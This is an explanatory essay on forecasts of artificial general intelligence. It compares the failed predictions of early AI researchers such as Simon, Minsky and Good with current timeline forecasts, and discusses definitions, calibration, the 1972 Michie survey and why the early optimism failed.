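# Should forecasts of artificial general intelligence be treated with the same caution as the predictions of the 1950s?

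## What is being compared, and what would "the same caution" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all intellectual work at human level or above. Nobody has yet built a system that everyone accepts as AGI, but researchers have been predicting when it will arrive almost since the first programmable computers. In the 1950s and 1960s, several founders of the field wrongly expected machines to match human intelligence within a few decades. Many forecasters now expect AGI within years or decades, and critics cite the earlier failed predictions as a reason to doubt the current ones.

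Henshall (2024), in *When Might AI Outsmart Us?*, compares forecasts by Herbert Simon and Shane Legg. Simon, who later won the Nobel Prize for economics and the Turing Award for computer science, wrote in 1960 that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Legg, a co-founder of the AI company Google DeepMind, gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. Henshall understands why a reader might dismiss Legg as another pioneer who has forgotten earlier failures, but gives reasons for taking him seriously. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Legg's own company, also cites Simon's sentence as an example of misprediction and calls the record of AI forecasters "underwhelming".

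Simon set a deadline of 1980, and his prediction had clearly failed by then. Legg gave even odds of AGI by 2028, so if it hasn't arrived by the end of that year, his forecast will hardly have been a blunder. The two men may also have been predicting different things. Muehlhauser (2016), who went back to the original texts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, finds it unclear that Simon meant human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. Muehlhauser dates the peak of AI hype from 1956 to 1973, so "1950s-era" is a loose label for forecasts from about 1950 to 1973.

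### What the dates are dates for

TechRadar's *How Arthur C Clarke predicted the rise of AGI* (2026) gives both OpenAI's and Google's definitions of AGI. OpenAI defines it as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at "most economically valuable work". Google's definition requires a machine that can understand or learn any intellectual task a human can. A machine could take over most paid work and still not meet Google's definition because of one task it cannot learn.

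R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* shows how much claims about AGI depend on what the term means. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, says that AGI already exists, but he would count as AGI an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, says he is "70 to 80% there". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejects the framing and calls large language models, the systems behind chatbots, "deeply flawed imitators". Huang and Marcus could agree on every fact about today's systems and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

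People who survey researchers mostly use another term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which has two versions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) takes one from a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which machines can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The version in Katja Grace's surveys is much more demanding, because unaided machines must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In Grace's survey of late 2023, researchers gave a 50% chance of HLMI in this sense by 2047. When asked instead about the full automation of labour, they gave 2116.

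Sarma and colleagues at the research organisation RAND offer two explanations for that 69-year gap: full automation needs economic deployment as well as a capable machine, and respondents answer differently when the wording changes. If deployment explains the gap, the respondents gave sensible answers to two different questions, but if wording does, their dates are much less reliable than a figure like "2047" makes them look.

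Superintelligence, a step beyond AGI, is AI that far surpasses the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. The idea is as old as the early forecasts. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the century ended.

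Transformative AI is defined by its effects rather than its likeness to humans. Holden Karnofsky introduced the term in 2016 for AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord has in mind something like AI that has doubled the world's rate of technological progress or made half of all people permanently unemployable. One forecaster can therefore give a date for AGI and another a different date for transformative AI without disagreeing. Researchers at Epoch, which studies trends in AI, built a model that gives transformative AI a 50% chance by 2033. Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu told Henshall that this differs from forecasts like Legg's probably largely because transformative AI is harder to achieve.

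Forecasts also differ in which event they date. A capable system may exist first inside the company that built it. Wide use comes later, and measurable effects on productivity, jobs or national security come later still. Computer scientists tend to forecast when the system will exist, while economists tend to forecast its effects. As Sarma and colleagues note, a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045" may therefore both be correct.

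The terms are still useful. In the Forethought essay, Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers planning their route from below know what they mean by going into the cloud, and they start to argue about it only once the mist is around them. Some of that arguing has begun, and Ord mentions a case made in *Nature* that current frontier AI should already count as AGI. The vagueness is a bigger problem for a comparison across sixty years, because critics and defenders can make an old forecast look like a worse or milder failure by choosing the definition that suits them.

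### Reading a forecast with probabilities in it

A hypothetical forecaster in late 2026 gives AGI a 10% chance of existing by the end of 2028, 25% by the end of 2030, 50% by the end of 2036 and 90% by the end of 2060. The remaining 10% covers later dates and the possibility that AGI is never built. She considers 2030 the most likely single year for its arrival, with a probability of 8%.

Her median is 2036, the date by which she thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. Her mode, the single most likely date, is 2030. Her 80% interval runs from 2028, by which she gives AGI a 10% chance of having arrived, to 2060, by which she gives it a 90% chance. She expects the true date to fall outside that interval one time in five. The mode is six years earlier than the median because AGI cannot arrive before today but could arrive very late, which gives the forecast a long tail on one side. A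 newspaper could report her forecast as "expert says 2030" even though she thinks it 75% likely that AGI will not have arrived by the end of that year.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has published his probabilities for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that such AI will exist by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord, who uses this forecast as his main example in the Forethought essay, points out that when a forecast names a year, most people think they can complain if nothing has happened by then. Many media outlets reported *AI 2027* as a precise prediction, though it was meant as an illustration.

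A forecaster is well calibrated when their stated probabilities match results, so that about 70% of the events they call 70% likely happen. Checking this requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and Sarma and colleagues observe that AGI provides none, since it is a one-time event that has not occurred. A good record on precise, short-range questions does not show that a forecaster is well calibrated about AGI. Superforecasters, people with consistently good results in forecasting tournaments, do reasonably well up to about two years ahead, but the economist Ezra Karger told Henshall that it is unclear whether they do as well on longer-range questions such as those about AGI.

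Some AGI forecasts can already be scored because their deadlines have passed, and all of them were wrong, since AGI does not yet exist. Forecasts that turn out to be right, or that predict too late a date, stay open until AGI arrives. Until then, every expired forecast will be a failure, however good or bad the forecasters are as a group, and anyone who counts failures has to allow for that.

### Too early, and too sure

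Critics of the old forecasts often confuse optimism about dates, which means expecting an event too early, with overconfidence, which means stating too narrow a range, whether the range is early or late.

Good committed both. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until about 1972 to 1989, provided that it came within a century at all. By 1970 he was predicting the ultraintelligent machine for "c. 1994 ± 10", or 1984 to 2004. The targets are not quite the same, but his date was now much later, his range had grown only from about 17 years to 20, and he missed again. In 1977 John McCarthy, another founder of the field, guessed "five to 500 years", which was not overconfident but was little use for planning. Muehlhauser collected these statements.

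Forecasters can also be too confident that an advance is far off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would first solve one of the most important unsolved problems in mathematics in about 2054. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although the result still lacks formal validation. Todd had estimated a 7% chance of this happening by December 2027.

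### Three things that caution could mean

Someone who tells the invented forecaster to be more cautious could want her to move her dates later, or to widen her range, or to keep her numbers while other people let them count for less in their decisions. The advice looks like this in figures:

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her forecast now | 2028 | 2036 | 2060 | |
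| Dates ten years later | 2038 | 2046 | 2070 | AGI soon becomes less likely |
| Wider range | 2027 | 2036 | 2100 | Very early and very late arrival both become more likely |
| Less weight in decisions | 2028 | 2036 | 2060 | The forecast stays as it is, and plans depend on it less |

Later dates and a wider range have opposite effects on the probability of AGI in the next few years. She puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 at 10%. Making all her dates ten years later would take it well below that, while widening the range around the same median would raise it. A critic who asks for humility and concludes that AGI must be far away has asked for a wider range but moved the dates later.

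A forecaster can correct for optimism by moving the dates later and for overconfidence by widening the range. Ord favours a wider range in the Forethought essay, arguing that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to reasonably be confident in a narrow span of years. Sarma and colleagues come closer to giving the figures less weight. They want governments to treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for rather than point estimates to optimise around, much as defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing how probable it is.

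Giving a forecast less weight is different from assuming that nothing will happen. Ord gives the example of a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but acts as if it won't erupt because the experts also consider that outcome credible.

### The argument from the old failures

Muehlhauser describes a view that he and his colleagues had come across: people have repeatedly over-hyped AI in the past, so today's projections are probably too optimistic as well. Spelled out, the argument goes something like this:

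1. The early experts' forecasts of human-level AI failed badly.
2. Today's forecasts resemble them in the respects that caused the failure.
3. So today's forecasts deserve the same distrust.

Muehlhauser describes the distrust as a distrust of optimism, which would mean forecasting later dates for AGI. Other people may draw a different kind of caution from the same premises, and an argument for one kind does not necessarily support the others.

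Judging whether the early forecasts failed badly requires checking the archives for what people wrote, what they meant by it, and whether the famous quotations represent the field. In the earliest survey that Muehlhauser knows of, from 1972, 27% of 67 British and American computer scientists expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50. The 27% were plainly wrong, but the 42% expected them after 2022, and nobody can yet say that this was too hopeful. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* notes that public statements tend to be more optimistic than surveys. The best-known failures may therefore come from the most hopeful people.

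The claim that today's forecasts resemble those of the 1950s needs evidence about what caused the errors. Simon's generation and today's forecasters both work on AI and find it exciting, but that matters only if excitement produced the early mistakes. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) tries to show a shared cause. It argues that people who answer surveys about AGI dates are mostly people who already think AGI worth discussing, so the surveys lend scientific credibility to enthusiasm the respondents already had. Some selection is plausible, and Müller and Bostrom acknowledged it in their own survey, but that doesn't establish how many years it takes off the median date. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, points to a confident forecast that has already failed. In April 2024 Musk expected AI smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025, and he now promises superhuman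 ability at anything digital by the end of 2027. This is stronger evidence about Musk than about forecasters in general.

There is also evidence against the resemblance. Todd finds that most forecasts of the past 18 months underestimated how fast AI would progress. Muehlhauser thinks the failure of the early hype was well known and remembered in the field, which should make a simple repeat less likely. Today's forecasters can also draw on measured trends in computing power and investment. Neither side can tell which similarities matter without explaining why the early researchers went wrong.

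Whether the premises justify "the same distrust" depends on how often comparable forecasts have come true and how far one run of failures should shift a probability that also rests on newer evidence. Even if the argument fails because today's forecasts only weakly resemble those of the 1950s, they could still be poor for other reasons. Sarma and colleagues list several, including tests of AI ability that systems max out within a couple of years and influential forecasting models that no independent team has systematically tried to reproduce.

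## What did the early researchers predict?

The predictions that critics cite came from a handful of people. The mathematician Alan Turing made his in 1950. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky helped to organise the 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wrote one of the first programs that could discover mathematical proofs, and I. J. Good published his predicted dates between 1959 and 1970. Only some of their predictions were about human-level AI, and a few of the deadlines are vague.

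| Year | Who | Prediction | Deadline | Stated uncertainty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Turing | A computer passes for human at least 30% of the time in five-minute conversations | About 2000 | A belief, which he called a conjecture | Met by 2025 |
| 1955 | McCarthy, Minsky and two others | "Significant advance" on language, abstraction or similar problems | Summer 1956 | "One or more" of the problems | Too vague to score |
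| 1957 | Simon and Newell | Chess champion, important theorem, admired music, psychology theories as programs | 1967 | None on the dates | Chess in 1997; the rest depend on judgement |
| 1959 | Good | Really useful artificial brain | 1972 to 1989 | Only "odds on" within a century | Missed |
| 1960 | Simon | Machines capable of any human work | 1980 | None | Missed |
| 1961 | Minsky | Machines surpass people in general intelligence | "Within our lifetime" | "May" | Not by his death in 2016 |
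| 1962 | Good | Machines take over the hardest problems of science | 1978 | A guess, with a range for the cost only | Missed |
| 1965 | Good | Ultraintelligent machine | 2000 | "More probable than not" | Missed |
| 1967 | Minsky | Artificial intelligence "substantially solved" | Within a generation | None | Missed |
| 1970 | Good | Ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 | Ten years either way | Missed |

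### Turing's five-minute conversation

In Turing's imitation game, now better known as the Turing test, a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing (1950) believed that in about fifty years computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ would play so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. He saw no harm in publishing such conjectures as long as nobody confused them with proved facts.

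Turing was almost exactly right about storage, but his forecast about conversation came true about 25 years late. According to *Variations of the Turing Test* (2009), personal computers with 10⁹ bits of main memory, about 128 megabytes, became common around the end of the millennium. The record holder for conversation in 2009, a program named Elbot, had convinced only 3 of 12 questioners, or 25%, that it was human. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran five-minute games in which each questioner talked to a person and a machine at once. Questioners picked the language model GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when its instructions told it to play an introverted young person who uses slang. Without that persona, they picked it 36% of the time, still above the 30% Turing had predicted.

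The forecast was also fairly undemanding. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules, to check that their questioners could spot a weak machine. Among participants recruited online, ELIZA still passed for human in 27% of games, within three points of the score Turing expected around 2000. Reaching that score is therefore not much evidence of human-level intelligence.

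Machines are less likely to pass as human in longer conversations. When Temtsin (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, removed the time limit, only one participant mistook the language model for a person. Temtsin concludes that claims of machines passing the test are premature. That may be right about the test Turing had in mind, but his 1950 forecast was for only five minutes of questioning.

Turing gave a much later date for the harder version of his test, with no questions barred. In a BBC radio discussion in January 1952, he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance, as the philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. That forecast, for 2052 or later, is still open and could turn out to be too pessimistic. Proudfoot calls it a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass his test around 2000. She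 is right about the unrestricted test, but he did give roughly that date for the five-minute one.

### A summer at Dartmouth and ten years to a chess champion

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues asked for a two-month study by ten people. They wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could solve, and improve themselves. They thought a well-chosen group could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these in a summer. They also conjectured that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence, but gave no date.

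*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) calls the Dartmouth proposal's predictions "very wrong", because every task in it proved much harder than the organisers claimed and remained unfinished almost sixty years later. The paper also says that the proposal's full text doesn't read as especially overconfident. "Very wrong" seems too harsh, since a modest success on one problem could count as the significant advance the proposal promised. McCarthy's disappointment is better evidence that the organisers had hoped for more. Muehlhauser quotes him as saying in 2006 that the workshop fell short of his expectations mainly because "AI is harder than we thought".

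Simon and Newell were much more specific. On 14 November 1957 Simon gave a talk that the two had written together, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. The text came out the next year as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*, and Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts. Within ten years, they predicted:

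1. A computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing.
2. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them.

They could cite some results. One program had learned to tell an O from an A, their own program found proofs of theorems, another played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several could play rudimentary chess. Simon warned the audience that successful programs of this kind were "still very few", but he gave no similar warning about the ten-year deadline.

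The chess prediction is the easiest to judge. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997, thirty years late and on vastly more powerful hardware. Whether the theorem prediction came true depends on what counts as an important theorem. Todd reports an unvalidated result from September 2026 that may be the first to meet a very demanding standard. The music prediction is even harder to judge. Simon mentioned that a computer at the University of Illinois was already composing music that a competent judge found aesthetically interesting, so a sympathetic critic could have declared the prediction fulfilled almost at once.

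Simon never conceded that the predictions had failed. A year after Deep Blue's win, he discussed them with Rapaport by email (Rapaport and Simon, 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in the equivalent position he would make them again, for the same reasons. That is a generous assessment of predictions with a ten-year deadline. It would make more sense if he cared mainly about whether machines would do these things at all.

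None of the four ten-year predictions amounts to AGI. In the same talk, Simon also made the broader claim that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind, but he gave no date. Muehlhauser thinks that, next to the ten-year predictions, this sounds as though Simon expected highly general systems within a few decades. That reading is reasonable, but saying the talk predicted human-level AI by 1967 wrongly applies the ten-year deadline to the broader claim.

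### Good and Minsky on human-level machines

Muehlhauser traces Good's predicted dates for an artificial brain through four texts. In 1959, Good guessed that it would arrive between 1972 and 1989, provided it arrived within a century at all. He called arrival within a century "odds on", or more likely than not, so he may have given no better than even odds of success by 1989.

In 1962 I. J. Good described how researchers might develop artificial general intelligence. They would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Matching a human baby would cost many times more, and matching a baby Newton slightly more again. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a better one. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978, without giving a range for the date, and that it would cost 10 to the power of 8.7 ± 1.0 dollars, or roughly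 $50 million to $5 billion.

In 1970, Good gave a central date of 1994, which was 16 years later than his earlier estimate of 1978. So he did adjust for the lack of progress, but not by enough.

Minsky's statements became more confident. In 1961, aged 33, he wrote that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence", and that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. The "may" means this was hardly a firm forecast. At a panel discussion that year, he said he doubted it but thought it possible that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it only had more memory. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is about 2.9 million times as fast as the 704.

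By 1967 Minsky no longer hedged. He wrote that he was "convinced" that within a generation few parts of the intellect would remain beyond machines, and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. This may be the most damaging of the early predictions, because it concerns intelligence in general, leaves little room for doubt and comes from Minsky's own writing.

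### Simon's sentence and the passage around it

Simon's sentence about machines doing any human work, published in 1960 and again in 1965, is part of a discussion of comparative advantage. Under this economic principle, people and machines should each do the work where they are relatively most productive. If a machine can do a hundred times as much bookkeeping as a person and twice as much digging, it is better at both, but it still makes sense to have the machine keep the books and the person dig.

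Simon expected that in 1980 people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in rough manual work, in controlling some machines, in some kinds of problem solving that nobody had reduced to a routine, and in services that need face-to-face contact. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. That doubt is fair if the term requires machines to do every job more cheaply than people, because Simon expected that people would still be worth employing.

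Simon distinguished between what machines could do technologically and what would make economic sense. He predicted that machines would be technologically capable of all human work by 1980, without exception. Quoting him as predicting the end of human employment by then is a misreading. But the distinction is a weaker defense of his forecast if the question is AGI, because his prediction about capability was badly wrong.

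### The quotation that Minsky denied

The most extravagant prediction of the period appeared in November 1970, in a *Life* magazine article about Shakey, a robot at Stanford. The journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being "in from three to eight years". The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and a few months later it would reach genius level. Darrach wrote that other researchers found the timetable somewhat wishful and often asked for 15 years instead.

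Minsky denied having said it. According to evidence Muehlhauser collects from several histories of the field, Minsky rejected the quotation as soon as he saw it in print, wrote a long rebuttal, and later called it "made up" in an interview. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. He also said Darrach described seeing Shakey roll down the hall, although the team had never demonstrated anything for him because they were changing computers at the time.

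Minsky had an obvious motive to disown an embarrassing forecast, and Muehlhauser did not find a copy of the rebuttal. But the article contains errors that can be confirmed without relying on Minsky. Darrach misspelled the robot's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also claimed that Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. This article alone is too weak a source to attribute the quoted forecast to Minsky or the 15-year estimate to his unnamed colleagues.

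Even without it, Minsky doesn't look like a cautious forecaster. He later said that he had believed McCarthy's estimate of "four to four hundred years" at the time, but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of him endorsing that estimate is from 1981. His 1967 statement is much closer in time to the article and considerably more hopeful.

### The people who expected less

Other researchers were more careful. J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist, published a widely read paper in 1960 about people and computers working in partnership. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone could not do much thinking or problem solving of military significance until 1980. Simon expected machines to be able to do all human work by that year. Licklider estimated that the partnership would take five years to develop and then be useful for 15, but he added that the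 15 "may be 10 or 500".

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, was also doubtful. He expected remarkable advances within ten or twenty years in heuristic programming, the approach that Simon and Newell used. But he wrote in 1963 that the prospect of machines becoming smarter than people and taking over was "a long way in the future", if it ever came. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, heard McCarthy and Minsky make the optimistic case at the 1961 panel. He asked in reply how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it.

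McCarthy's "five to 500 years" is weaker evidence of early caution. Muehlhauser could trace it back only to 1977, after the first hopes had collapsed. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec recalled that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade. Moravec's account is second-hand and was written 25 years later, but together with McCarthy's disappointment over Dartmouth, it suggests that McCarthy began as an optimist.

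Most early researchers left no dated predictions. The great majority of early AI publications don't discuss how fast the field would advance, and Muehlhauser suggests that sceptics may have had less reason to write down their expectations.

### The 1972 survey

The only survey of the period, reported in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973), provides a partial check. Researchers estimated when there would be computing systems with intelligence "at the adult human level", which is close to what people now mean by AGI. Of those surveyed, 27% said 20 years or less, 32% said 50 years, and 42% said more than 50 years.

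Muehlhauser and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* both put the number of survey participants at 67, while other accounts put it at 63. The percentages don't show which is right, because no whole number of people rounds to 32% of 67 or 42% of 63. Perhaps four of the 67 skipped this question, but that is a guess. Four extra answers would change each percentage by at most about four points, so the general picture is the same with either number.

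The median of fifty years given in some accounts is less exact than it looks, because respondents had to pick from a short list of answers with nothing between 20 and 50 years. In total, 27% chose 20 years or less and 59% chose 50 years or less, so the middle respondent was in the 50-year group. If the people in that group really expected dates spread evenly between 20 and 50 years away, the median would be about 42 years, or 2014 rather than 2022.

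The survey has other weaknesses. AI Impacts notes that Michie said little about the method and that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. The respondents apparently gave no probabilities, so their answers can show optimism about dates but not overconfidence. The timing also matters, since a survey ten years earlier might have found many more people on Simon's side. In July 1972 the mathematician James Lighthill completed a review of the field for a British research council, *Artificial Intelligence* (Lighthill 1972), which included a section on "past disappointments".

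Armstrong and colleagues treat Michie's figures as one piece of evidence that experts who publish predictions hold different views from the rest of their field. The gap is large. Simon's deadline passed 46 years ago and Minsky's about 30 years ago, while the survey's median date passed 4 years ago, in 2022, or 12 years ago, in 2014, on the more generous spacing. If AGI arrived in 2036, the typical respondent would have been 14 to 22 years too early on a forecast of roughly half a century, and Simon 56 years too early on a forecast of twenty.

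By 1972, the field as a whole was too optimistic, but much less so than its most famous members. At least 59% of the respondents named a period that has now ended. The 42% who said only that it would take more than fifty years have been right so far.

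## Why did the early predictions fail, and could anyone have known?

The founders of AI based their optimism on programs that worked. By 1957 Newell and Simon's Logic Theorist had proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a founding work of modern logic. Two years later their General Problem Solver could solve the puzzle of getting missionaries and cannibals across a river without the cannibals eating anyone. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) reviewed these successes field by field and found a recurring pattern of early success on simple tasks, large claims, and then unexpected difficulties.

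Herbert Gelernter's geometry program found a neat proof that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles. W. R. Ashby, a leading authority in the field, wrote that the greatest mathematicians had missed this proof for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus found that a historian credited it to Pappus, who lived around AD 300. In 1960 Gelernter wrote that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. By 1965 Dreyfus could list this as a failed prediction.

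### Why small successes did not grow

Many of these programs worked by searching through possible sequences of steps. A puzzle with three choices at each of six steps has 3⁶, or 729, sequences, which even a 1950s computer could check. A chess player has about 30 legal moves in a typical position. Looking six moves ahead, three for each player, means checking 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences, and looking ten moves ahead means checking about 590 trillion. A machine that checks a million sequences a second would need about 12 minutes for the six-move search and almost 19 years for the ten-move search. Making the machine 900 times faster would let it look only one move further for each player in the same time.

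This growth is called the combinatorial explosion. Checkers programs could handle it because players have fewer options and must capture when they can. Arthur Samuel's program beat a former Connecticut champion. Chess programs needed heuristics, or rules of thumb for ignoring unpromising moves. Dreyfus observed that every heuristic then in use either threw away some good moves or risked leaving far too many to examine.

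McCarthy wrote in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that the usual purpose of a heuristic was to reduce it. He blamed some of the failed predictions on a different mistake. The inventors of GPS and of a later system called PLANNER believed that any problem-solving ability would fit into their general scheme, and they published predictions with deadlines on that basis. McCarthy thought computers might have met those deadlines if the inventors had been right about their schemes.

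A 1982 *Fortune* article that Muehlhauser quotes calls this kind of error the "first-step fallacy", the assumption that because a simple program works, researchers are already on the way to a machine with practical intelligence. Dreyfus had made the same point in 1965. If any movement towards a goal counts as progress, he wrote, then someone who climbs a tree has made progress towards the moon. Some first steps do lead to the goal, but the fallacy is to assume this without checking whether the same method still works on harder problems.

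### What people find easy

Many early researchers believed that anyone who understood great chess playing would understand the core of human thought, according to a 1983 history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, also quoted by Muehlhauser. On that view, a computer chess champion within ten years would have put general intelligence within reach. But there were already brilliant chess players who were unexceptional at everything else. In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, though it could not do anything like the full range of human work.

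The researchers also misjudged which tasks would be hard. Seeing, moving and understanding ordinary speech turned out to be much harder to program than formal reasoning, a pattern now called Moravec's paradox. Computers of the 1950s could do mathematics that had previously required highly skilled people, so tasks that any child could do looked easy by comparison. Armstrong and colleagues think the Dartmouth organisers had no reason at the time to suspect that these tasks would be harder.

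Predictions about machines that read printed text are an example. In August 1957 the translation researcher Edwin Reifler expected a device that could read a whole page at a glance within about two years. In 1959 the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who collected failed prophecies, passed on the estimates he considered best, which put a reliable and versatile print reader five years away. In 1963 Anthony Oettinger, who had built the first mechanical dictionary for translation, expected machines that could read only very uniform material, such as ordinary typescript.

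Language also required common sense. Bar-Hillel gave the example "The box was in the pen," from a story about a boy who looks for his toy box and finds it. An English reader knows that the pen must be a playpen, because a toy box won't fit inside a writing pen. A program with only a dictionary and a grammar can't tell. Bar-Hillel thought it hopeless to supply a machine with everything people know about the world. He said translation researchers had been so confident because they had quickly solved many problems, but the few that remained were the hardest.

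### Weak computers and dates without a method

The computers also had very little memory. Nathaniel Rochester, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, had designed the IBM 701. It had 73,728 bits of memory, or about 9 kilobytes. Turing had thought that even the five-minute conversation in his test would take about 13,600 times as much. Armstrong and colleagues point out that anyone who expected to match the brain with such machines was assuming that most of the brain's processing was wasted. They think this assumption was neither obviously right nor obviously wrong in 1955.

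Better hardware would have helped with chess, but researchers still wouldn't have known how to build a mind. Claude Shannon wrote in 1963 that the simulated nerve networks of the day had a few thousand neurons at best, while the brain had some ten billion (the modern estimate is 86 billion). He added that even with ten billion circuit elements, nobody would know how to connect them.

That missing knowledge made the dates very hard to estimate. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish between "grind", which takes only hard work and money, and "insight", which requires a new idea. Managers can often predict how long grind will take, but not when someone will have a new idea. McCarthy seems to have accepted this by 1977, when he said AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first.

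The early forecasters mostly gave dates without saying how they had worked them out. I. J. Good offered 1978 "for what it is worth". Simon and his colleagues wrote in 1958 that reaching their goals would take "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs, but they had no measured rate of progress to extrapolate. Armstrong and colleagues cite research that found experts do best on repetitive tasks with prompt feedback. The Dartmouth organisers had plenty of feedback about computers, but nobody could have had any about building a human-level machine.

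Researchers got some feedback on their intermediate goals, but it had little effect. When Newell, Shaw and Simon described their chess program in 1958, they said it was not yet fully debugged. The following year the mathematician Norbert Wiener told a meeting of philosophers that chess machines could answer a master's moves correctly into the middle game. In October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat the program in 35 moves. Dreyfus complains that its creators kept quiet about such defeats, and that Simon's next article announced a program for "highly creative" endgames. Dreyfus was a hostile critic, but he quotes the original papers, and they support his complaint that the claims exceeded the results.

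### What was known, and when

Someone listening to Simon in 1957 had little evidence against his predictions. The programs were new, and their failure to improve wasn't yet visible. Muehlhauser adds that people took long-range forecasting more seriously then than they do now, and that the main studies showing how badly experts do at it came much later.

The evidence was better by 1961. At a panel discussion that year, Shannon explained that a computer can imitate another machine only if someone can fully describe that machine, and that nobody could fully describe the brain. He noted that computers had precise wiring and mostly did one small operation at a time, while the brain seemed to have partly random connections and do many things at once. He suspected that translation and pattern recognition might need a different type of computer, which could be very difficult to invent. Shannon raised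 these doubts despite having some sympathy for AI. A friend had once charted scientists by how far they believed computers could think and placed him "a little left of center", on the believers' side.

Minsky predicted in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. His confidence is harder to excuse than Simon's ten years earlier, because readers had more reason to doubt such predictions by then. Dreyfus had published his critique in December 1965. In 1966 an advisory committee found that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text and saw no immediate prospect of one. The US government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects, according to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes.

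### Dreyfus's argument

Hubert Dreyfus came to the subject through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at RAND. Brey (2001) recounts that RAND hired Hubert as a philosophical consultant to evaluate its AI programme, which Newell and Simon led. Hubert concluded that they were on the wrong track.

Dreyfus's central claim was that people avoid the combinatorial explosion because they don't search the way machines do. In one experiment a chess player, thinking aloud, noticed that an enemy rook was undefended and only then began to work through possible moves. Dreyfus thought the player couldn't have found the rook by checking every piece, because Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves had estimated that a person considers far fewer than 100 positions when analysing a move. He proposed that a background awareness of the whole board, which he called fringe consciousness, had drawn the player's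 attention to the rook.

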